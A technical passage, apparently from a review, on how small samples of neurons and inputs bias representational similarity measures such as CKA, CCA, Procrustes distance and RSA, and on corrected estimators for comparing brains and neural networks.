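The calculations in the previous section start from a known population and predict what a recording will show. Experimenters have only the recording and must infer the population's properties from it, so Kang and colleagues also use their theory for this inference. From a few dozen recorded neurons and a fully observed network, they estimate how strongly each of the population's response patterns overlaps with each of the network's. They then use these estimates to compute the CKA that a complete recording would have given.

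Estimating CKA doesn't require inferring the overlaps, because the input-and-neuron-corrected estimator corrects the bias by fixing the self-terms. But the overlaps also show which patterns a brain region and a network share, and they can correct other scores, such as the truncated canonical correlation analysis that ranked two models in the wrong order. Inferring them requires more assumptions than correcting CKA alone.

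### From the recording back to the population

The algorithm estimates the matrix M of overlaps between the population's eigenvectors and the network's, Mᵢₐ = ⟨uᵢ, wₐ⟩². It uses two quantities the experimenter can measure, the sample eigenvalues λ̂ᵢ and the overlaps between the recording's eigenvectors and the network's, M̂ᵢₐ = ⟨ûᵢ, wₐ⟩².

The first step is to estimate the population's eigenvalues. They can't be estimated one by one when there are fewer neurons than inputs. With 200 photographs and 30 neurons, for example, 170 sample eigenvalues are exactly zero, whatever the population's eigenvalues are. Kang and colleagues therefore assume that the population eigenvalues follow a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−b), so they only need to estimate the exponent b.

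Drawing a line through the sample eigenvalues on a logarithmic plot would give the wrong exponent, because sampling distorts them. In simulations they came out too large when b was 1.1 and too small when b was 2.4. The algorithm therefore uses random matrix theory to work out which sample eigenvalues each candidate exponent would produce. If ρ_b is the predicted density of sample eigenvalues for exponent b, a fraction i/P of them should lie above the i-th largest:

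$$\int_{\hat\lambda_i}^{\infty}\rho_b(\lambda)\,d\lambda=\frac{i}{P}$$

The best exponent is the one that comes closest to satisfying this for the observed eigenvalues. Kang and colleagues derive an explicit formula for the integral, but only for q well below 1, meaning many more neurons than inputs. Most electrode recordings have more inputs than neurons, so they require a numerical solution.

The second step is to compute the self-overlap matrix Q with the formula from the previous section, which needs only P, N and the population eigenvalues. The population's eigenvectors are unknown, but the formula doesn't need them because random mixing affects all directions alike.

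The third step undoes the spreading of the sampled eigenvectors. When the network is fully observed, the measured overlaps are on average QM. The algorithm looks for the M that best reproduces them,

$$\min_{M}\;\sum_{i,a}\left(\hat M_{ia}-(QM)_{ia}\right)^2\qquad\text{with }0\le M_{ia}\le 1$$

and puts the result, together with the fitted eigenvalues, into the spectral formula for CKA.

### Why plain inversion fails

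It would be simpler to multiply the measured overlaps by the inverse of Q. A made-up case with two patterns shows the trouble. Suppose that neuron sampling mixes them according to

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and that one of the network's patterns coincides with the population's first, so its true overlaps are 1 and 0. On average, the recording's two eigenvectors will have overlaps of 0.6 and 0.4 with it. But individual overlaps vary between recordings however many inputs there are. If this recording happens to give 0.7 and 0.3, inversion returns 1.5 and −0.5, which are impossible values for a squared inner product. An error of 0.1 has grown to 0.5.

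Averaging over repeated or resampled recordings reduces such errors, but it can't help if Q has no inverse. If the two patterns mix completely, every entry of Q is 0.5, and the expected overlaps are both 0.5 whether the network's pattern matches the first one, the second one or an equal blend. The weak patterns in a real recording are close to this condition. With 200 photographs and 30 neurons, the 170 eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are interchangeable, so 170 rows of Q are identical. According to Kang and colleagues, Q is invertible only when there are far more neurons than inputs.

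In the first example, restricting the overlaps to values between 0 and 1 gives exactly 1 and 0, the right answer. This is partly luck, because the true values lie at the ends of the allowed range. If they were 0.6 and 0.4, the expected overlaps would be 0.52 and 0.48, and with the same error of 0.1 the algorithm would again return 1 and 0. This kind of mistake usually changes CKA little, because patterns that mix strongly have similar eigenvalues and so get similar weights. But it would badly mislead someone who wants to know which of the two patterns the network shares.

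Kang and colleagues also describe a truncated inverse, which inverts only the part of Q that preserves most of the information. It can be numerically unstable and can return overlaps outside the allowed range. It might help to require that the overlaps of one pattern with all the patterns of the other system add up to 1, as they must. The published algorithm doesn't enforce this, so its CKA can in principle exceed 1.

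#### How much the leading patterns settle

The algorithm recovers only the first few patterns reliably. Kang and colleagues argue that this is enough because those patterns contribute most to CKA. In the earlier example with eigenvalues i^(−1.2), the first three patterns accounted for 91% of the score.

Relying on the few recoverable patterns is less safe when comparing the brain with a different system, because the network's strongest patterns might match weak patterns in the brain. With the same eigenvalues, the brain's patterns from the fourth onward can contribute at most 0.30 to CKA, the square root of the remaining 9%. This is a worst case, but 0.30 is as large as many reported scores for brains and networks. The recoverable patterns are enough when the two systems share their strongest patterns, but we can't assume they do when the true CKA is low.

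### Tests on simulated and recorded neurons

In the simplest simulation, both systems had the same Gram matrix, so the true CKA was 1. With about 20 neurons, the raw score was far below 1, while the inferred score was close to 1. The inferred overlaps among the ten leading patterns were also much closer to the true values than the measured overlaps were.

The simulation was designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions. It was also favorable because, when two systems are identical, every true overlap is either 0 or 1, and the constraint pushes estimates toward those values.

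Kang and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing one layer in two separately trained networks, where the spectrum was real and the systems weren't identical. Their estimates were still close to the true CKA, even with few neurons and images.

For brain data, they compared recordings from V2 with 32 vision models, including ResNets, MobileNets and vision transformers. They used a projection to reduce the 103 recorded neurons to 20 dimensions, so each dimension was a mixture of many real neurons, as in the theory. The inferred scores were consistently higher than the raw scores, but this is weak evidence that the method works, because it would raise the scores even if the size of the correction were wrong. A better test would check whether 20 neurons give the same inferred score as all 103.

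Kang and colleagues add that some models with low raw scores may be more similar to the brain than they appear. The raw scores are surely too low, but a change in the models' order is harder to justify, since having few neurons doesn't systematically change a ranking by CKA. If the algorithm reorders the models, the cause is more likely to be chance errors in the overlaps, or how the algorithm handles them, than the removal of a bias.

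The most informative test compared the 168 neurons from macaque IT with WideResNet50. The inferred CKA varied more between samples than in the tests on networks alone, but was fairly consistent across numbers of neurons and images. As the number of neurons increased, the average inferred CKA stayed the same with few images but rose with many.

The rise means that the estimator did not remove all of the bias. Its estimates from small samples were still too low, and 168 neurons are too few to tell where the rise would stop. One possible cause is the assumed power-law spectrum. More images add more weak patterns, and the recording contains little information about whether these follow the same power law as the strong ones.

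### Checking the assumptions

#### A power-law spectrum

The best-known evidence for power laws comes from mouse visual cortex. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) found that the variance along the n-th pattern of response to natural images was proportional to 1/n. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the result persisted after the experimenters removed that spectrum from the images.

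The dataset was unusually large, with about 10,000 neurons and 2,800 natural images, and each image was shown at least twice. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* explains that the repeats made it possible to separate the response to the image from the noise. Cross-validated principal component analysis does this by measuring how strongly the responses in one presentation covary with those in the other along each principal component, so noise that differs between presentations averages out.

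Other recordings also show power-law spectra. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in monkeys but warns that 166 neurons may be too few to determine it. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* finds that spectra from human brain scans follow a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions.

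*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2025) shows that a broken power law fits the mouse data better than a single one, with one exponent for the early patterns and another for the late ones. The variance of the late patterns falls faster than 1/n, so the representation has substantially fewer dimensions than the earlier analysis implied.

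A calculation with made-up exponents shows how much this could matter. With 2,800 images and eigenvalues that fall as 1/i throughout, the participation ratio is about 44, and the CKA measured between 30 neurons and a fully observed network would be 63% of the true value. If the eigenvalues instead fall as 1/i up to the tenth and as 1/i² after that, the participation ratio is about 9.5, and the measured CKA would be 86% of the true value. If the true CKA were 0.6 and the second spectrum were the real one, the raw score would be about 0.52, and a correction based on the first spectrum would raise it to 0.82.

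The actual algorithm fits its exponent to all the sample eigenvalues, so it would probably arrive at an intermediate value and make a smaller error. Kang and colleagues mention broken power laws as a possible extension. This would add at least two unknowns, the second exponent and the position of the break, and a recording of 20 or 30 neurons contains very little information about either.

#### Neurons as random mixtures

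The theory treats each recorded neuron as a random blend of the whole population. Wang, Mai and colleagues provide indirect evidence about this assumption in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*. They recorded activity across the brains of larval zebrafish, with about 2,000 small regions per fish, each probably covering several neighboring neurons. Then they picked random subsets of the regions and computed the eigenvalues of each subset's covariance matrix.

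The eigenvalue curves for subsets of different sizes nearly coincided when plotted against rank divided by the number of regions. This was no longer true when the eigenvectors of the full covariance matrix were replaced with random ones and its eigenvalues were kept.

The altered matrix is close to what Kang and colleagues assume, because choosing neurons from a randomly rotated population amounts to taking random mixtures of the original neurons. The comparison suggests that sampling changes the eigenvalues of real neural activity differently than the theory predicts. An exponent fitted with the theory would then be inaccurate, even if the population's eigenvalues followed a power law.

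The zebrafish were hunting or behaving spontaneously, so these eigenvalues don't describe responses to a fixed set of images. The assumption also seems to matter less for the raw score than for the exponent, since the theory predicted the raw scores of the IT recordings well. Wang and colleagues also distinguish random sampling from recording every neuron in one region. Their model predicts that dimensionality grows differently with sample size in the two cases.

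#### Trial noise

Kang and colleagues assume that experimenters have averaged away most of the noise by repeating each image. Many datasets have too few repeats for this. When there are many neurons, noise that is independent across them adds roughly the same amount to every eigenvalue. If it adds 0.01 to each of the eigenvalues i^(−1.2), the first grows by 1%, the tenth by 16% and the hundredth by 250%. The spectrum then seems to fall more slowly than it does, so the fit underestimates b.

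The input-and-neuron-corrected estimator is much less vulnerable to independent noise, because this noise doesn't bias its HSIC estimates. Noise shared by many neurons is a problem for both methods.

#### A complete system on the other side

Kang and colleagues treat one system as fully observed in their tests, which suits comparisons between brains and artificial networks. The theory also covers two sampled systems, but the algorithm would then have to undo the mixing on both sides. It would also start from overlaps that sampling has reduced twice, which can leave little signal to recover.

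The algorithm estimates the score that all the neurons would give on the same P inputs, so it doesn't remove the bias from having few inputs. For example, if two unrelated systems both have a participation ratio of 50, their CKA on 200 images would be about 0.2 even with every neuron included, and an algorithm that worked perfectly would report that value.

### Estimating only the moments

Kang and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier methods by Kong and Valiant and by Chun, Chung and Lee, which estimate the moments of the spectrum. The k-th moment is the sum of the eigenvalues raised to the power k (some papers divide by the number of eigenvalues). The first moment is the total variance, and the second is, up to a constant factor, the self-term in CKA's denominator.

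An unbiased estimate of a moment follows the same rule as the corrected self-term. For the third moment, with the inputs held fixed, take three different neurons n, m and l, multiply their inner products around a loop, and average over all such triples:

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^3\approx\frac{1}{N(N-1)(N-2)}\sum_{n,m,l\ \text{distinct}}(x_n^\top x_m)(x_m^\top x_l)(x_l^\top x_n)$$

Here x_n is the list of centered responses of neuron n, and the eigenvalues are those of the population's Gram matrix divided by the number of neurons in the population. A loop of k distinct neurons gives the k-th moment. If the inputs are also a sample, they must be distinct too.

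The first two moments of the spectrum are enough to correct the participation ratio and CKA's self-terms, without assuming a power law. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that CKA can be corrected this way, but object that the method ignores the eigenvectors, and they call their own estimate more complete. For a single CKA score, ignoring the eigenvectors seems to be an advantage, because it avoids having to assume a form for the spectrum.

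Moments don't identify which patterns two systems share. They also can't correct truncated canonical correlation analysis, because that score depends on individual eigenvectors. Two moments don't fully determine the spectrum either. Wang and colleagues give the example of eigenvalues 7, 7 and 1 and eigenvalues 9, 3 and 3. Both sets sum to 15 and have a participation ratio of 25/11, or about 2.3, so neuron sampling would lower CKA by about the same amount for both. But a modest recording could identify the leading pattern of the second set, while no recording could distinguish the two leading patterns of the first, because they are equally strong.

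Higher moments add detail, mainly about the largest eigenvalues. For eigenvalues i^(−1.2) and unlimited inputs, the largest accounts for 18% of the first moment, 72% of the second and 90% of the third. Weak patterns soon have almost no influence on the moments as the order increases. *A new approach to inferring the eigenspectra of high-dimensional neural representations* therefore uses unbiased moments to fit the parameters of an assumed curve, such as a power law. Kang and colleagues suggest that such a fit could replace the first step of their algorithm. It would be easier to extend to a broken power law but would still depend on choosing the right kind of curve.

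### Counting dimensions from a small table

The participation ratio is the simplest quantity that moments can provide. The earlier rule for its plug-in estimate, 1/γ̂ ≈ 1/P + 1/N + 1/γ, follows from counting pairs. Let x_in be the centered response of neuron n to input i, scaled so that its average square is 1. Then

$$\frac{1}{\hat\gamma}=\frac{1}{P^2N^2}\sum_{i,j,n,m}x_{in}\,x_{jn}\,x_{im}\,x_{jm}$$

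In a fraction 1/P of the terms, i and j are the same input. These terms are products of two squares and average about 1 if all inputs evoke responses of similar overall size. In a fraction 1/N of the terms, n and m are the same neuron, and these terms also average about 1 if all neurons have similar variance. The remaining terms average about 1/γ. Adding the three contributions gives the formula.

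With P = 200 inputs, N = 100 neurons and a true participation ratio of γ = 50, for example, the plug-in estimate is about 29. Chun and colleagues compare the formula to the law for resistors in parallel. The estimate is smaller than each of P, N and γ, just as the total resistance is smaller than the smallest individual resistance.

One could solve the formula for γ, which turns 29 back into 50. Real inputs and neurons vary in overall size, however, and the formula then no longer holds. The estimator of Chun and colleagues doesn't need this assumption. It is a ratio of two averages:

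$$\hat\gamma_C=\frac{\langle x_{in}^2x_{jm}^2\rangle-2\langle x_{in}^2x_{jm}x_{lm}\rangle+\langle x_{in}x_{jn}x_{lm}x_{rm}\rangle}{\langle x_{in}x_{jn}x_{im}x_{jm}\rangle-2\langle x_{in}x_{jn}x_{jm}x_{lm}\rangle+\langle x_{in}x_{jn}x_{lm}x_{rm}\rangle}$$

The angle brackets are averages over distinct inputs i, j, l and r and distinct neurons n and m, and x_in is now the raw response. The second and third terms on each line do the centering. The denominator is the same corrected self-term as in input-and-neuron-corrected CKA. Both averages are unbiased, but their ratio has a small bias. The estimator takes about as much computation as the plug-in formula once the sums over distinct indices are rewritten as ordinary sums.

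Correcting for noise requires one more change. If every image was shown twice, two of the four responses in each product can come from the first presentation and two from the second. Noise that is independent between presentations then averages to zero. Two presentations are enough for this, whereas averaging the responses across presentations first would leave some noise in the table, however many presentations there were.

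#### Brains and a language model

Chun and colleagues tested the corrected estimate in a simulation with a true dimensionality of 50 and some added noise. They varied the number of inputs with neurons fixed at 100, and the number of neurons with inputs fixed at 200. The estimate stayed near 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, with visible error only in very small samples.

They then took subsets of four brain datasets: the mouse recordings of Stringer and colleagues, electrode recordings from macaque V4 and IT, and human fMRI. In all four, the corrected estimate changed least with the size of the subset. Correcting only for inputs removed the dependence on the number of inputs but left the dependence on the number of neurons, and correcting only for neurons did the reverse. Since nobody knows the true dimensionality of these regions, the test shows that the estimate is stable but not that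 it is correct. For example, if the electrodes reached only one kind of cell, the estimate would be stable but would describe only that kind of cell.

Every neuron in an artificial network can be recorded, so usually only inputs are limited. Chun and colleagues measured the dimensionality of the 4,096-unit layers of a Llama 3 language model. They used 483 sentences in each of nine languages, took the model's response to the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each sentence, and averaged the results across languages. As expected, correcting for the limited number of neurons made almost no difference, and correcting for the limited number of inputs alone worked as well as correcting for both.

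With only a tenth of the sentences, the plug-in estimate was much too low. It still showed dimensionality rising toward the middle layers and then falling, but, as the formula predicts, it hid finer differences between layers that the corrected estimate revealed. With 48 sentences, a layer with a true participation ratio of 50 would appear to have about 24 dimensions, and one with 100 would appear to have about 32, so the second would seem to have only a third more dimensions than the first instead of twice as many.

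## How other similarity measures behave with few samples

CKA is built from averages of products, so leaving out terms that pair an input or a neuron with itself corrects most of its bias. Other popular scores invert covariance matrices, take square roots or rank distances, and this correction doesn't always work for them. Small samples inflate some of these scores far more than CKA, while others have the same chance level at every sample size.

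### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's neurons whose responses correlate most strongly. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pair of sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the system with fewer neurons has no dimensions left. A common summary of the resulting canonical correlations, ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, is the mean of their squares.

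Projectors make this mean easy to calculate. If X is the centered table of A and has fewer neurons than inputs, the matrix H_A = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ projects any pattern across the inputs onto the patterns that weighted sums of A's neurons can produce. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, show that the squared canonical correlations are eigenvalues of H_A H_B, so their mean is

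$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H_AH_B)}{\min(N_A,N_B)}$$

H_A has the same eigenvectors as A's Gram matrix, but all its nonzero eigenvalues are 1. When both systems have N neurons, the mean squared correlation is therefore the CKA they would have if all their patterns were equally strong. Making the patterns equally strong raises the participation ratio to N, its maximum, and chance similarity rises with it.

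To find the chance score, suppose that B's responses are Gaussian noise. Centering leaves P − 1 dimensions, and B's neurons span N_B of them at random. No direction is special, so on average H_B shrinks every centered pattern by the same factor, N_B/(P − 1). The trace of H_A is N_A, which gives

$$\mathbb E\left[R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}\right]=\frac{N_AN_B/(P-1)}{\min(N_A,N_B)}=\frac{\max(N_A,N_B)}{P-1}$$

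Two unrelated systems with 100 neurons each score 0.5 when compared on 201 inputs. For any two tables of this size whose neurons are linearly independent, 0.5 is also the exact average score over all shuffles of the inputs, whether or not the data are Gaussian.

The score reaches 1 when the larger system has P − 1 such neurons, because weighted sums of them can then reproduce any response to the inputs. Some correlations reach 1 with fewer neurons. If N_A + N_B is greater than P − 1, the two subspaces must intersect, and N_A + N_B − (P − 1) of the correlations equal 1. With 150 neurons in each system and 201 inputs, 100 of the 150 correlations equal 1.

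The largest correlations are the most misleading. If a and b are the numbers of neurons in A and B divided by P − 1, the squared correlations of large unrelated systems spread between

$$\lambda_\pm=\left(\sqrt{b(1-a)}\pm\sqrt{a(1-b)}\right)^2$$

provided that a + b is below 1. Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulated independent systems with 100 and 150 neurons and 500 inputs. The formula puts their squared correlations between about 0.01 and 0.75, although the true values are all 0. A real relationship doesn't remove the problem. *Roy's Largest Root Test Under Rank-One Alternatives* (2013) shows that the largest canonical correlation is also biased upward when the two systems share one strong pattern.

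Bykhovskaya and Gorin describe tests that compare the largest correlation with the value independent data would produce. These tests can show that two systems are related, but they don't estimate how similar the systems are. They also require inputs that are close to independent draws, unlike successive frames of a video.

Recording too few neurons has the opposite effect and lowers the score. In the simulated population with 300 equally strong dimensions, each sample of N neurons spans a random N-dimensional subspace. The calculation above applies with 300 in place of P − 1, so with unlimited inputs, two samples from the same population have a mean squared correlation of N/300, or 0.07 for 20 neurons and 0.67 for 200. But if one side is complete, the score is 1 for any number of neurons recorded on the other side, because each recorded neuron is a weighted sum of the complete system's neurons.

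#### Truncation in SVCCA

Before applying CCA, *SVCCA* (2017) replaces each system's neurons with their strongest principal components, on the grounds that many weak directions in a network are mostly noise. The usual rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance.

Keeping only D_A and D_B components of the two systems lowers the chance level of the mean squared correlation to max(D_A, D_B)/(P − 1). With 201 inputs, reducing each system from 100 neurons to 20 components lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1. SVCCA normally uses the mean of the unsquared correlations, which has a higher chance level. It is about 0.27 with 20 components and 0.64 with 100, based on the distribution of correlations for large unrelated systems.

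Truncation helps only if a few components hold most of the variance. A layer of 4,096 independent Gaussian neurons, measured on 200 inputs, has 199 sample eigenvalues of similar size. A 99% cutoff would keep about 196 of them, and the mean squared correlation with an unrelated layer of the same kind would be about 0.98. Truncation can also discard real patterns, because they can drop out of the leading components when few neurons are recorded. This led a truncated CCA to rank two models of an artificial brain in the wrong order.

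#### Weighting in PWCCA

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives weak directions less weight instead of discarding them. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) introduced it in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* after comparing layers during training with their final state. Many canonical correlations were still changing long after the networks' performance had settled. Directions that had stabilized early stayed stable, which suggested that the rest were noise and that a plain mean of the correlations would underestimate similarity.

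Let hᵢ be A's i-th canonical pattern, scaled to length 1, and xₙ the centered responses of its neuron n. PWCCA is the weighted mean

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_n\left|\langle h_i,x_n\rangle\right|$$

Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA on artificial pairs of networks with some shared dimensions and some unrelated ones. As the share of unrelated dimensions grew, the plain mean dropped sharply, SVCCA dropped less, and PWCCA changed little.

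PWCCA's weights correct for unimportant directions, which is a different problem from having too few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the absolute values and the correlations in the PWCCA formula gives the R² of a linear regression that predicts A's neurons from B's. Averaged over shuffles, this R² is exactly N_B/(P − 1), however A's variance is distributed. Weighting by variance therefore doesn't lower the chance level of this closely related score, and it is unlikely to lower PWCCA's by much.

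Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) found the same in experiments. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, they scored pairs of independent random tables while varying the numbers of inputs and dimensions. Scores from CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, so some unrelated tables appeared almost perfectly aligned.

Because width affects the score, Morcos and colleagues compared networks of different widths using 128 random filters from the final layer of each. This equalizes the chance levels but doesn't remove them. It also leaves out more of a wide layer than of a narrow one, which should make wide networks look less alike. They still found that wider networks converged to more similar solutions, so the sampling probably didn't create that result.

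### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance, also called shape distance, rotates one system's cloud of points to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. If a(x) and b(x) are the centered responses to input x, and both systems have N neurons, the squared distance is

$$d^2=\min_{Q}\;\mathbb E\,\lVert a(x)-Q\,b(x)\rVert^2=\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B-2\lVert\Sigma_{AB}\rVert_*$$

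Here Q can be any rotation or reflection, Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices of the two systems, and Σ_AB holds the covariances between A's neurons and B's. The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Dividing it by the total variances gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\lVert\Sigma_{AB}\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A\;\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B}}$$

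For the cats and dogs, Σ_AB has singular values 2 and 2 and each network has a total variance of 5, so the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. CKA was 0.47 for the same networks. Procrustes distance gives weak relationships more weight than HSIC does, because it adds up the singular values rather than their squares. Both d and the angle θ satisfy the triangle inequality, which makes them suitable for clustering large collections of networks.

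The sum of singular values is hard to estimate from few inputs. Even when two systems are unrelated, random errors in the measured covariances produce positive singular values. One can also see this as overfitting, since a rotation in many dimensions has enough freedom to line up unrelated points. Measured distances are therefore too short and similarities too high, especially for systems that are far apart.

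Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, derived limits on this error. Let B now be a bound on the size of the responses, such that no response vector is longer than B√N. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\frac{|\hat d^2-d^2|}{N}\le\frac{2B^2N\log(2N)}{3P}+\frac{2B^2N\sqrt{\log(2N)}}{\sqrt P}+\left(\frac{B^2}{\sqrt P}+\frac{2B}{\sqrt{NP}}\right)\sqrt{2\log\frac6\delta}$$

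The middle term dominates when inputs are plentiful. They also constructed an unfavorable case, with many neurons and far more inputs than neurons, in which the error is

$$\frac{|\hat d^2-d^2|}{N}=\frac{16B^2}{3\pi}\sqrt{\frac NP}$$

The upper bound and the error in the constructed case both shrink as 1/√P, so halving the error takes four times as many inputs, and no general guarantee for the plug-in estimator can improve on this rate. When the number of neurons N doubles, keeping the error the same takes four times as many inputs according to the upper bound but only twice as many in the constructed case. For 40 neurons and B = 1, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 11,500 inputs in the constructed case, while the middle term of the upper bound alone would require 2.8 million.

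By the same calculation, two unrelated systems with N equally strong, independent dimensions have a plug-in cos θ of about 0.85√(N/P) when the number of inputs, P, is much larger than N. With 100 neurons and 10,000 inputs, this chance score is 0.085, compared with about 0.01 for CKA.

#### An estimator with adjustable bias

An unbiased correction like Song's works for HSIC because squared covariances are products. The square root that turns squared singular values back into singular values isn't a product, so Pospisil and colleagues approximate it with a polynomial. Let s₁, s₂, … be the singular values of Σ_AB. Then

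$$\lVert\Sigma_{AB}\rVert_*=\sum_i\sqrt{s_i^2}\approx\sum_i\sum_{p=0}^{m}c_p\,(s_i^2)^p=\sum_{p=0}^{m}c_p\,W_p,\qquad W_p=\sum_i s_i^{2p}$$

The moments W_p have unbiased estimates, so the only bias comes from the polynomial's approximation error. A more accurate polynomial gives more weight to high moments, whose estimates are noisy. The experimenter sets a limit on the worst-case bias, and an optimization chooses coefficients that stay within it while limiting the variance. Resampling the inputs gives an estimate of the variance. The worst-case bias and the variance together give a confidence interval, which the plug-in estimator lacks.

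In simulations with a true similarity of 0.2, the new estimator had little bias even with few inputs, but its estimates varied widely. The plug-in estimates varied little but were too high. The new method's 95% intervals missed the true value in only 2.3% of simulations, so they were somewhat wider than necessary.

Pospisil and colleagues then used the mouse recordings of responses to 2,800 natural images. Because most neurons were too noisy, the researchers kept the 80 with the clearest signals in each recording and split them into two sets of 40. When they used a different 400 images for each set, the responses were unrelated by design. The new estimator correctly gave about 0, and the plug-in score was too high. When they compared the same 40 neurons across two presentations of the same images, the true value was 1, and the plug-in estimate was more accurate. The new estimator's intervals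 covered almost the whole range.

For two sets of neurons responding to the same 400 images, the intervals again ran from about 0 to 1. Using all 2,800 images narrowed the range to between 0.25 and 0.75. Pospisil and colleagues conclude that small populations in one region are only moderately similar. This fairly describes the 40-neuron samples, but not necessarily the larger populations they were drawn from. Two random samples of 40 neurons from the population with 300 equal dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.3, even with unlimited inputs and no noise. The moment estimator corrects for having too few images, but not for the similarity lost by sampling too few neurons.

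In a test on two image classifiers, the experimenters could use a very large number of images, which removed the uncertainty about the true similarity. The plug-in score was again too high with few images. The size of the error depended on how quickly the eigenvalues fell, so comparing many networks with few images could partly rank them by dimensionality.

### Representational similarity analysis

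Neuroscientists have long compared systems with representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each system, RSA computes the distance between the responses to each pair of inputs, then it compares the two tables of distances. Researchers use different distance measures and different ways to compare the tables, and the effect of a small sample on the score depends on the combination they choose.

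Williams shows that RSA with squared Euclidean distances becomes identical to linear CKA if one centers both distance matrices and compares them by cosine similarity. Each distance is D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij, where K is the Gram matrix. The first two terms are constant along a row or a column, so centering removes them and leaves −2 times the centered Gram matrix. This version of RSA therefore has all of CKA's biases, and the corrected CKA estimators fix them.

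Without centering, cosine similarity has a high minimum because distances are never negative. Williams points out that no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring it below 1/3. For the cats and dogs it is 0.79.

Another common choice is the Pearson correlation between the distances, using each pair of different inputs once. Its chance level is exactly 0 for any number of inputs and neurons, because shuffling the inputs gives every pair the same average distance in B, which makes the average covariance with A's distances zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* places RSA in a family of measures whose chance score grows with width, but that doesn't apply to this version. For the cats and dogs, the correlation is −0.04. This exactly matches input-corrected CKA because every photograph evokes a centered response of the same size.

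#### Distances from a sample of neurons

A squared distance is a sum over neurons, so it can be estimated from a random sample of them. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* argues that a modest sample can be enough, just as a survey of 500 people can estimate a country's average height. In simulations that Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte describe in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, distances from about 50 randomly sampled neurons correlated well with the true distances.

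Whether 50 neurons are enough depends on the dimensionality. If responses are Gaussian, the correlation between two systems' squared distances, taken over random pairs of inputs, equals their population CKA. Having too few neurons therefore lowers this correlation by the same factor as it lowers input-corrected CKA. The correlation between 50 neurons and a complete copy of the same population would be about 0.92 if the dimensionality γ is 10 and 0.38 if γ is 300.

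Brain scans raise a further problem, because a voxel averages many neurons. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte model each measurement as a weighted sum of neurons with independent random weights w. If r and r′ are the population's responses to two inputs, the expected squared distance per measurement is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\lVert r-r'\rVert^2+\mathbb E[w]^2\left(\sum_n r_n-\sum_n r'_n\right)^2$$

The second term depends only on the difference in total activity. It vanishes if the weights average zero, but a voxel's weights are all positive. With 10,000 neurons and weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, differences in total activity are exaggerated about 170-fold relative to all other differences. A recording could then seem to distinguish inputs only by how much total activity they evoke.

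Subtracting each response pattern's mean across voxels removes this distortion exactly in expectation. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte suggest that the popular correlation distance works well in brain imaging because it includes this subtraction. The correlation distance also rescales every pattern to the same variance, which made the estimates worse in their simulations, so they recommend subtracting the mean without rescaling. The proof that subtraction removes the distortion assumes that each voxel mixes neurons at random, whereas real voxels average neighboring neurons, which often respond alike.

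#### Noise makes everything look farther apart

Noise increases squared distances on average, even when the noise itself averages to zero. If two images evoke identical responses in 100 neurons, and each measured response has independent noise with variance 1, the squared distance between them averages 200 instead of 0. Equal noise for every image adds the same amount to each squared distance on average, which inflates an uncentered cosine similarity but leaves the average covariance between distances unchanged. If stronger responses are noisier, the images that evoke them appear too far from all the others, which distorts the Pearson correlation too.

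Cross-validation removes this bias in the same way as the noise correction for the participation ratio, by multiplying values from two separate presentations. Let x_i⁽¹⁾ and x_i⁽²⁾ be the responses to image i in two presentations and S the covariance matrix of the noise across neurons. The cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or crossnobis distance, is

$$\hat d_{ij}=\frac1N\left(x_i^{(1)}-x_j^{(1)}\right)^{\top}S^{-1}\left(x_i^{(2)}-x_j^{(2)}\right)$$

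The inverse of S gives less weight to noisy directions. As with corrected HSIC, some estimates are negative when the true distance is zero. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) recommends this distance for most functional MRI data.

#### Resampling subjects and inputs

A study with a handful of people and images also needs to show that its result would hold for other people and other images. Schütt and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the observed one with replacement. They found that drawing people and images at the same time, to account for both, counts measurement noise three times.

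Let V_S, V_I and V_E be the variances due to subjects, inputs and measurement noise. Resampling only subjects gives V_S + V_E, resampling only inputs gives V_I + V_E, and resampling both gives V_S + V_I + 3V_E. Their correction combines the three results so that the noise counts once:

$$2(V_S+V_E)+2(V_I+V_E)-(V_S+V_I+3V_E)=V_S+V_I+V_E$$

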